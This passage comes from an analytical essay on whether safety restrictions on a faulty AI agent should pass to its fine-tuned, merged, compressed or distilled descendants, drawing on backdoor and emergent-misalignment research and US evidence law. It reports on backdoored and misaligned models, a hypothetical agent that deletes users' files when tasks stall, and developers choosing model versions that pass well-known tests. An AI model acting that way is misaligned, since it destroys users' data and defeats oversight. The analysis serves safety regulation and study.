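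*Backdoor4Good* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use. It planted harmless conditional behaviours in models, then fine-tuned the models on the kinds of data a customer might use. The behaviours often survived training on general instructions, but training on code, which was less like the original data, could weaken them. If the same holds for faults, B is more likely to have kept A's faults when its developer trained it on similar agent tasks.

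Faults that need no trigger may be easier to reverse. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on insecure code could make it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour. But *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports only a partial recovery in a model that also processes images. In one example, further training on harmless data lowered an answer's misalignment score from 95 to 55.

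A's fault falls between these cases because it appears only when a task stalls, but tasks stall often. The most useful question for B's developer is therefore whether the fine-tuning data included stalled tasks and what the agent did in them. Thousands of examples of an agent stopping to ask the user might well have removed the fault. If the data had no such examples, B probably still has it.

### Safeguards that disappear

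Fine-tuning can also remove behaviour that A's developer wanted to keep. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews evidence that training on entirely harmless data partly removes a model's safeguards. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), Llama 2 and Mistral models became easier to attack after fine-tuning on harmless data for mathematics, sentiment classification or code.

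*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several explanations. Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of a reply, or depend on a small fraction of the weights, so unrelated training easily disrupts it. Models may also revert to behavior from their original training, which used far more data. None of these explanations requires bad intent, and B's developer might not know anything had changed.

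B can therefore keep A's deletions and also help with requests that A would have refused. A reviewer who tests B only for A's known fault would miss the second problem. The same evidence is a reason not to let B inherit a good record from A, since A's test results describe the weights before B's developer changed them. Fine-tuning usually leaves enough of A in place to justify suspicion of B, but it can remove enough to make A's clean results unreliable evidence about B.

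### Directions that related models share

If B does delete files, a reviewer with access to its weights can ask whether it does so by the same internal mechanism as A. Researchers look for such mechanisms as directions in a model's activations. A direction is a list of numbers $v$, one for each activation in a layer, and the activations $h$ can point along it to a greater or lesser extent. If $v$ has length 1, a researcher can remove it by computing

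$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

and letting the model continue from $h'$. If the bad behaviour becomes rarer, and removing a random direction makes no difference, the direction helps to cause the behaviour.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied three models that other researchers had made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Fine-tuning had shifted their activations in almost the same direction. The shifts scored 0.90 on a measure of agreement, compared with 0.11 for random changes of matching size.

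Nadaf also extracted a small set of directions from the original model by comparing its activations on prompts that described the speaker as reckless and prompts that described the speaker as careful. Adding these directions to the original model's activations, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45% of the time. Removing them throughout a fine-tuning run on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data. Removing them from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only about a third of its misalignment.

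Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the components responsible for misalignment. They made three similar fine-tunes of a smaller Qwen model and ranked 368 attention heads by how much each contributed to the misaligned direction. Attention heads carry information from one position in a text to another. Three heads were in the top five for all three models, whereas two random lists of five would share at least one head only about 7% of the time. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the original model's output.

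| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers, unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The shared heads were also partly interchangeable. When the researchers transplanted the heads' outputs from one misaligned model into another, those outputs had 59% to 119% of the effect that the recipient's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. These tests used only nine prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain.

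Each study compared three models fine-tuned separately from the same original. The three shared a mechanism, and Nadaf's results suggest that it came from the original model. Some similarities also appear among models fine-tuned from different originals. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that fine-tuning that misaligned four different models strengthened the same kinds of internal features, including ones for sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened those for refusal and empathy.

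A reviewer who finds A's "deletion direction" in B therefore hasn't shown that B inherited its fault from A. The well-behaved model M comes from the same base model and may have the same direction without acting on it. The reviewer would learn more by measuring how far B's activations move along the direction when a task stalls, and by testing whether removing the direction makes B delete less often. If B does delete less often, the defect investigators have already studied in A probably affects B too, which would help them decide what else to test. A negative result would be weak evidence of safety, since most of the misalignment in Nadaf's experiment remained after the removal.

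A model can also keep traces of a fault after the fault is gone. Huang and colleagues examined one agent that had stopped transferring money after their treatment. They used a method that shows which words a middle layer is making more likely, and words linked to the old trigger were still among them. Follow-up work on the sleeper agents found that simple classifiers applied to a model's activations could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. Such classifiers are useful for deciding where to look, but a regulator concerned with safety shouldn't restrict B for a trace that no longer affects its behavior.

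### How merging combines two models

The earlier formula for E, which added shares of A's and M's weight changes to their base model, is one case of a more general method. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and its base model's weights a task vector:

$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0.$$

A developer can then build a new model by adding several of these differences to the base, each multiplied by a chosen number:

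$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\tau_i.$$

For E, $\lambda_A = 0.3$ and $\lambda_M = 0.7$. These add up to 1 because E is a weighted average, but they don't have to. A developer could set both to 1, and the resulting model would contain all of A's change and all of M's.

The numbers can also be negative. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on toxic comments until 57% of its output was toxic, then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model. Toxic output fell from 4.8% in the original to 0.8%, with little loss of fluency. Someone might similarly subtract A's difference from another agent to make it less likely to delete files. A rule that restricted every model made using A's weights would restrict that agent because of the change meant to make it safer.

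### Why 30% of the weights is not 30% of the behaviour

Even if a merge scales A's weight changes exactly, behaviour does not scale with them. Suppose that whether an agent deletes files in a stalled task depends on a score $s$, with

$$P(\text{delete}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

Let the base model's score be −6, so that it deletes in 0.25% of stalled tasks. A's fine-tuning adds 8, which takes the score to 2 and the rate to 88%. Suppose also that the score changes in proportion to the weights and that M's fine-tuning had no effect on it. E's score is then

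$$-6 + 0.3 \times 8 = -3.6,$$

and E deletes in 2.7% of stalled tasks, about a thirty-third as often as A.

If A's fine-tuning had added 20 instead of 8, A would delete nearly every time. E's score would be $-6 + 0.3 \times 20 = 0$, and it would delete in half of stalled tasks. A's share of the merge is 30% in both cases. A reviewer who saw only that one version of A deletes 88% of the time and the other almost always would hardly expect the two merges to differ so much. E's behavior also depends on M. If M had the same fault as A and its training had also added 8, E's score would be $-6 + 0.3 \times 8 + 0.7 \times 8 = 2$, the same as A's.

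Real networks do not follow this formula, but experiments show a similar pattern. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud et al., 2024) found that popular merging methods passed on misalignment along with expertise. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) measured how much passes on. It took models with emergent misalignment from training on bad medical advice and merged them in different proportions with either a harmless model or one misaligned from training on risky financial advice. The table shows how much of the broad misalignment remained. The percentages are relative to the original misaligned model for the harmless partner, and to a weighted average of the two parents for the misaligned partner.

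| Share of the medical model | Qwen2.5-14B, harmless partner | Qwen2.5-14B, misaligned partner | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless partner | Llama-3.1-8B, misaligned partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 89% | 77% | 92% |
| 80% | 62% | 91% | 45% | 86% |
| 70% | 37% | 83% | 19% | 88% |
| 60% | 10% | 96% | 5% | 83% |
| 50% | 1% | 95% | 1% | 92% |
| 40% | 0% | 96% | 0% | 91% |

When the partner was harmless, almost none of the misalignment remained at an equal mix. E's 30% share is lower than any in the table, so if M is harmless and A's fault behaves like this kind of misalignment, E has probably lost nearly all of it. If M has the fault too, E has probably kept most of it. A reviewer therefore needs to know as much about M as about A.

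Merging may remove a minor fault before a more serious one. Zhou and Rodolà compared broad misalignment, which was a side effect of training, with the bad medical advice that the models had learned directly. When the Qwen model's share was 60%, only 10% of the broad misalignment remained, but 37% of the bad medical advice did. In every model and proportion they tested, the bad medical advice persisted at least as much as the broad misalignment. Someone who checked a merged model with only general questions could miss that it still gave dangerous medical advice. E's reviewer should therefore test stalled tasks directly, especially if A learned file deletion from examples in its training data rather than as a side effect.

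### When the stated share is misleading

Zhou and Rodolà scaled the partner's weight changes to match the size of the misaligned model's, so that each model's percentage matched its share of the total change. Developers often skip this step. Suppose A's stated share is 30%, but its fine-tuning changed its weights five times as much as M's did. Then A contributes $0.3 \times 5 = 1.5$ units of change to E and M contributes $0.7 \times 1 = 0.7$, so A accounts for about two-thirds of the total.

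This imbalance can determine which behaviour survives. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) merged two versions of a small Gemma model, one trained to refuse harmful requests and the other to grade how harmful a medical request was. The merged models resisted 81 to 85% of attacks but lost nearly all of the grading ability. The paper attributes this to the refusal training's much larger changes to the weights. Imbalance also helped in one case. When Zhou and Rodolà did not match the sizes of the weight changes, one well-aligned partner removed both the broad misalignment and the bad advice, even at a 10% share of the merge.

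Developers can also discard or adjust some of the weight changes before combining them. When the misaligned Qwen model had a 90% share of the merge, a simple average kept 85% of its broad misalignment, but TIES, a method that trims small changes and resolves conflicts between the models, kept only 48%. E's developer should have to disclose the merging method and the size of each model's changes, as well as the 30% figure.

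Merging can also make a fine-tuned model safer. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that averaging a fine-tuned model with its earlier version reduces the loss of safeguards. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges only selected layers, and one of its Llama 3.1 models solved more mathematics problems than the ordinary fine-tune while giving fewer harmful answers than the model before fine-tuning. If B's developer averaged B with a safe earlier model, a rule that treated every merge as a source of risk would penalise the developer for a step that can make B safer.

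*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) goes further and argues that merging a safety-trained model with its base model always gives a result at least as safe as the base. In its experiments, safety scores fell towards the base model's as the base model's share rose, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely moved (they stayed between 60% and 62% for Qwen2.5-7B). The argument depends on fine-tuning having made the model safer. A's fine-tuning made it less safe, so adding part of A could make a merge less safe than the base model. The knowledge result matters if a regulator restricted A for the weapons knowledge it contains, because E could keep any of that knowledge that was already in the base model, however small A's share.

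Merging seems to be a poor way to create an ability that neither parent has. Zhou and Rodolà tested whether models that read another model's activations could name a secret word it had learned to conceal, a task they had not been trained on. One model had learned to classify activations and another to answer questions about system prompts, and each named the word less than 10% of the time. A third model, trained on both skills together, succeeded 23.7% of the time, but no merge of the first two did better than 12.6%. This is some reassurance that E won't have acquired a dangerous skill absent from both A and M, but it comes from a single unusual task.

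A merge can also make the remaining fault harder to find. If A deletes files in 10% of stalled tasks and E keeps 1% of that tendency, E deletes files in one stalled task in 1,000. A reviewer would need to run about 3,000 stalled tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a merged model's safety may change with how much capability a task requires, so the tasks should also vary in difficulty.

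### Compressed copies and adapters

Quantized copies, which store each weight less precisely, keep most of A's behaviour. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found that the direction behind a model's refusals stayed the same after quantization. Pruning, which deletes weights, shifted the direction, and the paper attributes pruned models' reduced safety to this shift. A pruned copy of A could therefore have weaker refusals.

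Individual answers are less stable than overall scores. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites work in which quantization changed 5 to 13.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse, although overall accuracy fell by less than 2%. In another study it cites, up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased, and the switches were much more common where the model had been uncertain. A developer might show that its quantized copy asks the user in the task where A wiped a database. If A had been almost as likely to ask, this is weak evidence that the copy is safer, because the copy may wipe a database in another task where A would have asked.

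Adapters, the sets of extra numbers that LoRA trains, need separate treatment because developers can distribute them without the model they modify. If A's developer made A by training an adapter on a harmless base model, everything that makes A harmful is in the adapter. Anyone who adds it to a fresh copy of the base model recreates A.

Shrinking the file wouldn't reliably remove the fault. Zhou and Rodolà kept only the largest quarter of the weight changes in their misaligned models. The Qwen model retained 74% of its broad misalignment and 86% of its bad medical advice, and the Llama model retained 57% and 80%. When they kept a random quarter instead, both behaviors almost disappeared.

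If B's developer also used LoRA, its adapter contains only the changes made after A. Added to the base model instead of to A, it gives

$$\theta_0 + (\theta_B - \theta_A),$$

which leaves out A's own weight changes. The result might work badly, since B's developer trained the adapter to operate on top of A, but it has no direct copy of the fault. A regulator that restricts an adapter should therefore specify which model it modifies.

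### Which copies should inherit automatically

An exact copy of A, a quantized copy and A's own adapter should inherit its safety restriction without further proof. They can be expected to have the same fault, and requiring new tests for each would let a developer delay a restriction by publishing the same model in another format. A lightly pruned copy should also inherit the restriction, unless its developer pruned it specifically to remove unsafe behaviour, as *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) proposes, and can show that this worked.

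B should start out restricted, but its developer should be able to lift the restriction by showing that B does well in tests on stalled tasks and harmful requests. Huang and colleagues' figures don't give the probability that B still has the fault, because their second round of training was unlike ordinary customisation. But they show that B might not have it, so B shouldn't stay restricted permanently just because of the model it came from.

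The evidence is too weak to presume that E deletes files merely because 30% of it came from A. If M is harmless and its weight changes were similar in size to A's, the fault has probably almost disappeared. If M has the same fault, or A's changes were much larger than M's, E should be treated like B. Zhou and Rodolà merged only adapters and measured bad advice rather than an agent's actions, so E still needs its own tests.

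## Test for an independent source and for inevitable discovery

Suppose A's fault is in how its developer trained it, for example on pirated books or on answers taken from a rival through thousands of false accounts. The developer of a descendant might argue that its model's ability came from another source, or that it was about to build an equally good model lawfully without A. In American criminal procedure, the first argument corresponds to the independent-source exception and the second to inevitable discovery. Both depend on what would have happened without the wrong, but they require different evidence.

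### Murray: a second, lawful search

The leading case on independent sources is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murray v. United States* (1988). In April 1983, federal agents watched two suspected drug dealers drive a truck and a camper out of a warehouse. Agents later stopped both vehicles and found marijuana. Several agents then forced their way into the warehouse without a warrant, saw burlap-wrapped bales and left without touching them. About eight hours later, they obtained a warrant with an application that did not mention the break-in, then went back and seized 270 bales.

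The Court held, by four votes to three, that prosecutors could use the bales if the second search was "genuinely independent" of the first. Justice Scalia wrote that it would not be independent if the agents had decided to seek the warrant because of what they had seen inside, or if they had told the magistrate what they had seen and so influenced his decision. The agents had not told the magistrate what they had seen, but the trial judge had never found that they would have sought a warrant without looking first, so the Court sent the case back for a decision on that point.

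Justice Marshall objected in dissent that only the agents' testimony could show what they had intended. The same team had done both searches and had not begun to seek a warrant before breaking in. He expected officers to search illegally first to see whether a warrant was worth the trouble. Scalia replied that officers who already had good grounds for a warrant would be foolish to risk losing all the evidence in the building by entering illegally, and that judges need not believe implausible assurances. Marshall thought the clearest case of independence was a separate investigation shielded from anything the illegal search had found.

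### Nix: a search that would have succeeded

In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), the police had found the evidence only by unlawful means. Ten-year-old Pamela Powers had disappeared in Des Moines, Iowa, in 1968. The suspect, Williams, surrendered in another city, and the police promised his lawyer that they would not question him on the drive back. During the drive, a detective told Williams that the girl's parents deserved a Christian burial for her, and he led the officers to her body. The U.S. Supreme Court had already ruled that the detective's appeal violated Williams's right to a lawyer. It now had to decide whether prosecutors could use the body itself as evidence.

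About 200 volunteers had been searching roads, ditches and culverts, using maps that the officer in charge had divided into grids. He suspended the search when Williams offered to cooperate. One team was then two and a half miles from the body, which lay beside a culvert in what would have been the first grid of the next county. The officer already had a map of that county. According to testimony, the volunteers would have needed another three to five hours to find the body, which freezing weather would have preserved.

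The Court allowed the evidence. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the law should put the police "in the same, not a worse, position" they would have been in if they had done nothing wrong. The prosecution had to prove only that lawful discovery was more likely than not, and did not have to show that the detective had acted in good faith.

In separate opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court's decision, Justices Stevens and Brennan differed on the standard of proof. Stevens agreed with it because it made the prosecution bear the risk of any doubt its own violation had created. Brennan accepted the exception but wanted "clear and convincing" evidence, a stricter standard, because the court was judging something that never happened. The majority thought the ordinary standard was enough, since judges could check historical facts such as the search grids and the teams' positions.

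American appeals courts still disagree about whether the lawful search must already have been under way. The test is also less strict than the word "inevitable" suggests. Prosecutors in California need to prove only a "reasonably strong probability" of lawful discovery, according to *Chapter 61*, part of a manual for them, from the Alameda County District Attorney's Office.

### What each exception would require for a model

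To claim an independent source, D's developer would have to show that D's ability came from clean data and clean weights, as in Mukherjee and Chang's clean-lineage defence. Dated records are the best evidence. If the developer deposited the hash of a checkpoint before first sending a request to A, and that checkpoint already performed well, its performance cannot have come from A.

*Murray* also suggests that a developer that did use A can start again by deleting D and training a replacement on clean data. Both of Scalia's tests would then matter. A might influence the new training run indirectly, for instance if the developer used A to choose which human-written examples to include. The developer might also repeat only the experiments that had worked with A's answers. An author whose books trained A would have little ground to complain about that, because copyright doesn't protect knowledge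 of which experiments work. If A's developer had copied another company's model, that company would have a better complaint, because the copying would still be saving D's developer time.

Training data that looks independent of another developer's model may still derive from it. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to train its base model, V3, contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it denies adding them deliberately. An earlier version of R1 generated about 600,000 of the roughly 800,000 examples used in R1's supervised training. An investigator who read those examples would mostly find text from DeepSeek's own model, and would have to search V3's web data to find OpenAI's contribution.

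Inevitable discovery requires D's developer to show that it would have reached the same ability lawfully, and when. The equivalents of the grids and the extra map would be a training plan, signed data licences, reserved computing time and early results from a run that was already in progress when the developer first used A. A plan written after the complaint arrived would prove very little. The developer's best argument might be that it could have switched within days to another teacher, just as good as A, whose licence allowed distillation. It would still need to show that the other model was free of the same taint.

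Timing matters much more here than it did in *Nix*, where a delay of three to five hours in finding the body would have made no difference to the murder trial. A developer that would have needed two more years to match D without A gained a great deal from A.

### An ablation to measure what the ancestor added

An ablation is an experiment that removes one ingredient and measures what changes. Suppose that D's base model scores 40 on a test of agent skills and D scores 62. The developer trains a control from the same base model, with the same method and the same number of examples, but replaces A's answers with lawfully obtained ones. The control scores 58. The share of D's improvement that was available without A is

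$$\frac{58-40}{62-40} = \frac{18}{22} \approx 82\%.$$

The number of examples must match because extra training can raise a score by itself, as Mason-Williams and colleagues showed in experiments with uninformative teachers.

The ablation shows what the developer could have achieved without A, so it supports a claim of inevitable discovery. It can't show that D had an independent source, because D did train on A's answers. It also doesn't show that D learned only 18% of its new skill from A. A model may learn much the same things from A's answers as from the lawful ones, and one trained on A's answers alone might have reached 57.

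The control, however, does have an independent source. The developer could withdraw D and release the control instead, losing four points and ending up about where lawful training would have left it. If a developer insists that A made little difference, a court could reasonably ask why it won't make the switch.

The 82% figure also doesn't measure how likely the developer was to take the lawful route. Suppose the control's data consisted of 40,000 worked solutions from hired experts at $50 each, a total of $2 million, while A's answers cost $20,000. The experiment would show that the experts' solutions work, but the court would need budgets and contracts to decide whether the developer would have paid for them.

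The scores are also uncertain. If the test had 1,000 questions, the four-point difference between D and the control would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from zero to about eight points. At eight points, the share available without A would be about 64%. Under Stevens's reasoning, the developer should bear that uncertainty, so the court might use the 64% figure. Testing both models on the same questions would usually narrow the range, but one control is not enough because training adds its own variation. Tang and Yen's results differed noticeably between random seeds.

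DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, shows how easily someone could choose the wrong control. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and gave it no worked examples to imitate. The final R1 was trained with some worked examples and scored 79.8%. By the same arithmetic as before, reinforcement learning alone produced about 86% of the improvement. But both models started from V3, so both may have benefited from the OpenAI answers in V3's web data. To measure the effect of those answers, DeepSeek would have to train V3 again without them.

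The right control depends on how the developer used A. B's developer would repeat the fine-tuning on a clean model of similar ability. E's developer may not need to train anything, because M already exists. If M scores nearly as well as E, the merge gained little from A.

### The cost of controls and how to bias them

A control costs about as much as the training it repeats. If D's fine-tuning cost $200,000, three controls would cost $600,000, which a large company could afford but a small one might not be able to. One new training run for V3 would cost $5.6 million, based on DeepSeek's published figure. A developer could save money by training small models with and without A's data. But Mason-Williams and colleagues found that larger students copied more from their teachers, so small controls might understate what D gained.

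The developer also has an interest in making the control look good. It could train the control many times and report only the best result. If controls average 58 with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the best of 20 will score nearly 61 on average. Using that score would raise the estimated share available without A from 82% to about 95%. The developer might also use replacement data from a model that had learned from A, or choose a test of general knowledge when A's main contribution was skill at long tasks.

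The accusing company has the opposite interest. It could remove A's answers without replacing them, so that the control model would train on too little data and score badly.

Both sides can avoid most of these problems by agreeing on the data, the tests and the number of runs before anyone trains a model. The developer should have to report every run and spend no more effort tuning the control than it spent on D. The accuser should be able to choose some of the tests. In a large dispute, the court could have a neutral expert run the experiment, since each side would have reason to distrust the other's results.

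### Clean-room development as a precedent

Software companies have long used a clean room procedure to build a program that does the same job as a competitor's without copying it. One team studies the original and writes a description of what it does. A second team, which has never seen the original code, writes a new program from that description. The procedure is close to Marshall's idea of a shielded investigation.

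Mukherjee and Chang compare their clean-lineage defence to a clean room, citing *Sega v. Accolade* (1992) and *Sony v. Connectix* (2000). Accolade copied and disassembled Sega's games to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. Connectix repeatedly copied the PlayStation's built-in software while writing a program that imitated the console. In both cases, the court excused the copying as fair use because it gave access to functional features that copyright doesn't protect. The cases support the proposal less than the comparison suggests, because they protected companies that had copied during development, whereas the lineage rule would help authors act against products with unlawful copying in their history.

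*NEC v. Intel* (1989) is a better precedent for an ablation. Intel accused NEC of copying its microcode, the low-level instructions that control a processor. NEC in effect ran a control by having an engineer write new microcode in a clean room, without access to Intel's code. The result had many of the same similarities to Intel's, which the judge treated as strong evidence that the hardware's limitations explained the similarities.

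For models, keeping people apart isn't enough, because a team that had never seen A's answers might still train on web pages that contained them. The description passed to the second team also needs care. Cloud and colleagues showed that even lists of numbers can carry a teacher's trait to a related model, so a developer should not give the clean model anything A wrote, however harmless it looks. Instead, a person could write the description as a list of tasks the new model should perform.

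### Using a head-start ban to price the time saved

If a developer would have reached D's ability anyway but later, a court could impose a ban as long as the time the developer saved, as in Lemley's example of Anne and Benjamin. A 1965 trade-secret case shows how a court can set the length. A company had spent four years developing a precision tape recorder, according to LexPlug's *Winston Research Corp. v. Minnesota Min. & Mfg. Co*. The head of its research programme then left to start his own firm and hired some of the company's technicians. The new firm matched the machine in just over a year, according to Quimbee's *Winston Research Corp. v. 3M Corp*. The trial court banned the new firm from selling its version for two years. The original machine was about to go on sale, which would reveal the secret, and a lawful competitor would then need about two years to build a similar one.

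In the Ninth Circuit case *K-2 Ski Company v. Head Ski Co., Inc* (1974), a factory superintendent left K-2 for Head and took two trade secrets with him. The appeals court measured the ban on using them by how long Head would have needed to develop its ski legitimately, either independently or by reverse engineering. The trial court had set two years for one secret and one year for the other. K-2 wanted to ban the entire ski, but the appeals court upheld a finding that the whole process was not a secret. Head had already spent 27 months under a preliminary ban, which K-2 claimed Head had not obeyed. The appeals court told the trial court to consider whether those months had removed Head's advantage.

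The same method could turn D's four-point lead into a period of time. Suppose the developer's lawfully trained models had been improving by half a point a month. It would have needed

$$\frac{62-58}{0.5} = 8 \text{ months}$$

to close the gap. A court could keep D off the market for eight months while allowing the control on sale immediately. If D had already been off the market for three months during the case, the ban would last five more.

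The two cases differ on whose development time to use. In *K-2*, the court considered how quickly the defendant could have developed the product, while in the tape-recorder case it considered how quickly a legitimate competitor could have done so. If D's developer would have needed two years and a leading AI company six months, the first approach would produce a ban four times as long as the second.

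Such estimates are difficult even in slower industries. Oswald (2024) doubts that busy trial judges can routinely make such careful calculations, especially about trade secrets. The periods in dispute vary widely, from an eight-month preliminary ban over technology for making curly fries (Leagle) to the seven years a medical-device company sought in a 2024 case (Syfert). AI models become outdated quickly, so an eight-month ban might cover most of D's commercial life. A royalty for the same eight months could remove the gain without taking D away from its users.

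A ban that removes only the time saved is a weak deterrent, because a developer that loses its head start when caught and keeps it otherwise still comes out ahead on average. *Nix* accepted a similar result partly because an officer can rarely calculate in advance whether a lawful search would have succeeded. But a company planning to distil a rival's model can estimate how long lawful development would take and how likely the rival is to notice. If it goes ahead anyway, there is a good case for adding damages to the ban.

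### Why these exceptions do little for a dangerous model

Both exceptions aim to leave the wrongdoer no worse off than if it had obeyed the law. This is reasonable when the complaint is about pirated books or false accounts. But a safety regulator is trying to protect D's users. If D wipes a user's database, the user loses the same data whether D learned the habit from A or would have developed it anyway.

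If D and a control trained without A both delete files in 3% of stalled tasks in an ablation, the control is as dangerous as D, and the likely cause is something they share, such as their base model or the training method. The regulator would then have reason to test other models with the same base, including ones with no connection to A.

Proof of an independent source can help earlier, when the regulator is deciding how much to test D. If D's developer shows that it never trained D on A's answers, the regulator loses its main reason for suspecting D and might test it no more than any other model. That proof would not help if D then deleted files in the tests.

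Inevitability is somewhat relevant when the danger is that people will misuse what a model knows. If several freely downloadable models already give the same help with hacking, restricting D may prevent little additional harm. This argument depends on what attackers can already get, regardless of what D's developer would have built. It doesn't apply when the danger is that D will delete a customer's files, because the customer is no safer if other models have the same fault.

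## Test whether the link has weakened or the defect has been removed

A developer that used A and can't show that it would have done as well without A may still argue that A's influence has faded. Its model might be three generations removed from A, or might have had a lot of other training since. Criminal lawyers call this attenuation. The developer may also argue that it has deliberately removed the fault. The evidence cases offer no close parallel here, because nobody can repair an unlawful search afterwards.

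### Attenuation in Brown and Strieff

American courts judge attenuation by three factors from the Supreme Court's *Brown v. Illinois* (1975). One evening in May 1968, two Chicago detectives broke into Richard Brown's apartment, searched it, and arrested him at gunpoint when he came home. They wanted to question him about a murder and had neither a warrant nor good grounds to arrest him. At the police station, they told him he had the right to remain silent and the right to a lawyer. Less than two hours after the arrest, he made a statement implicating himself, and he made another early the next morning.

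The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the Illinois Supreme Court's holding that the warnings had broken the link between the arrest and the statements. If warnings always broke that link, police could arrest people unlawfully, read them their rights and use whatever they said. Courts must consider how much time passed between the arrest and the statement, whether anything significant happened in that time, and how purposeful and flagrant the misconduct was. No single fact is decisive, and the prosecution has the burden of proof. In Brown's case, little time had passed, nothing important had happened, and the detectives had admitted that they arrested him to investigate, so his first statement was inadmissible. The second was inadmissible too, because it resulted from the first.

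The factors can also conflict, as they did in *Strieff*. A Utah detective watching a suspected drug house stopped Edward Strieff without adequate grounds after he left it. The detective checked Strieff's identity, learned of an outstanding warrant for a traffic violation, arrested him on it and found methamphetamine. The detective found the drugs soon after the stop, which favoured excluding them. But the U.S. Supreme Court admitted them because the warrant was valid and predated the investigation, and the detective had been at most negligent.

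Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that the warrant was hardly surprising, since Utah's database listed more than 180,000 warrants for minor offences. The law professor Orin Kerr objected similarly on SCOTUSblog. He sees an intervening circumstance as an outside event that changes what one would expect to happen, and this stop went just as the officer would have expected.

### Applying the three factors to models

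A stored model's weights don't change with time. The nearest equivalents to elapsed time are the number of generations between A and the descendant and the amount of training unrelated to A. Neither reliably measures what remains from A. When Tang and Yen diluted a careless teacher model's answers with safer ones, one student model needed a larger share of safe answers than another before its behaviour recovered.

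An intervening circumstance might be safety work by people independent of A's developer. Kerr's definition helps to decide which work should count. Training on thousands of stalled tasks in which the agent stops and asks the user gives a reason to expect B to behave differently when a task stalls. Routine training in refusing harmful requests gives no such reason, so it deserves little more credit than the warnings in *Brown*.

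The purpose of the misconduct matters when a developer adds generations to hide a model's origin. Within a few weeks, a company could train one model on A's answers, use it to write training data for a second, use the second to teach a third, and release only the third. In a separate opinion in *Brown*, Justice Powell argued that flagrant violations should require "some demonstrably effective break in the chain of events", while technical violations should require much less. A regulator could similarly disregard generations that the company added to hide the model's origin.

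That approach makes most sense when the restriction is meant to deter, since the company's motive doesn't make the third model more dangerous. But a company that tried to hide the model's origin may also have picked a version that passes the well-known tests, so the reviewer should write new ones.

### Whether distance removes a trait

If each generation kept 60% of the previous generation's share of a trait, the share left after $n$ generations would be $0.6^n$. About 22% would remain after three generations, 5% after six and 0.6% after ten. A regulator could then exempt any model more than a set number of generations from A. The rule would work only if the share kept were roughly constant and known in advance, and experiments give little support for either assumption.

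Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a trait through ten generations of models in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, then repeated Cloud and colleagues' number experiment in a chain from each, using each model's filtered numbers to train a fresh copy of the original model as the next generation. When asked to choose an animal, the three models trained to prefer owls named the owl every time, their direct students in 55.6% of replies, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original model never named it in 300 replies.

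The first generation would have fitted the 60% rule well, but the tenth named the owl about 35 times as often as the rule predicts. After the initial drop, the average share kept at each step was 86% up to the fifth generation and 93% after that. The first step was unusual because it was the only one where the kind of training data changed, from text about owls to numbers. A developer who measured only that step and extrapolated would greatly underestimate how much remained in later generations.

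These chains may not be typical. The researchers chose two of the three starting models because those models' replies mostly passed the filter. In another chain, the model that preferred owls answered mostly in words, so the filter left almost nothing to train on and the preference disappeared. Ten generations are also too few to show whether the preference would disappear or settle at a low level.

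*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tracked seven traits, including sycophancy and cynicism about human nature, across successive generations of models. Each new model usually started from the same original model and was trained on its predecessor's writing. In most experiments, the traits faded or held steady. One trait, a mystical and effusive tone, lasted for at least 20 generations. When the models were trained on free-form documents, a trait became clearly stronger in only 12 of 270 runs, and growth usually came with obvious damage, such as replies made up almost entirely of emojis.

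Small changes in training could reverse the result. A superstitious optimism grew stronger when the researchers trained the first model on 24 examples, but nearly vanished by the sixth generation when they used 26. When they repeated the later generations with new random seeds, the optimism grew in none of ten repeats. Sycophancy, which had also grown in an earlier run, grew in five of ten. A measurement from one chain therefore does not reliably predict what will happen in another.

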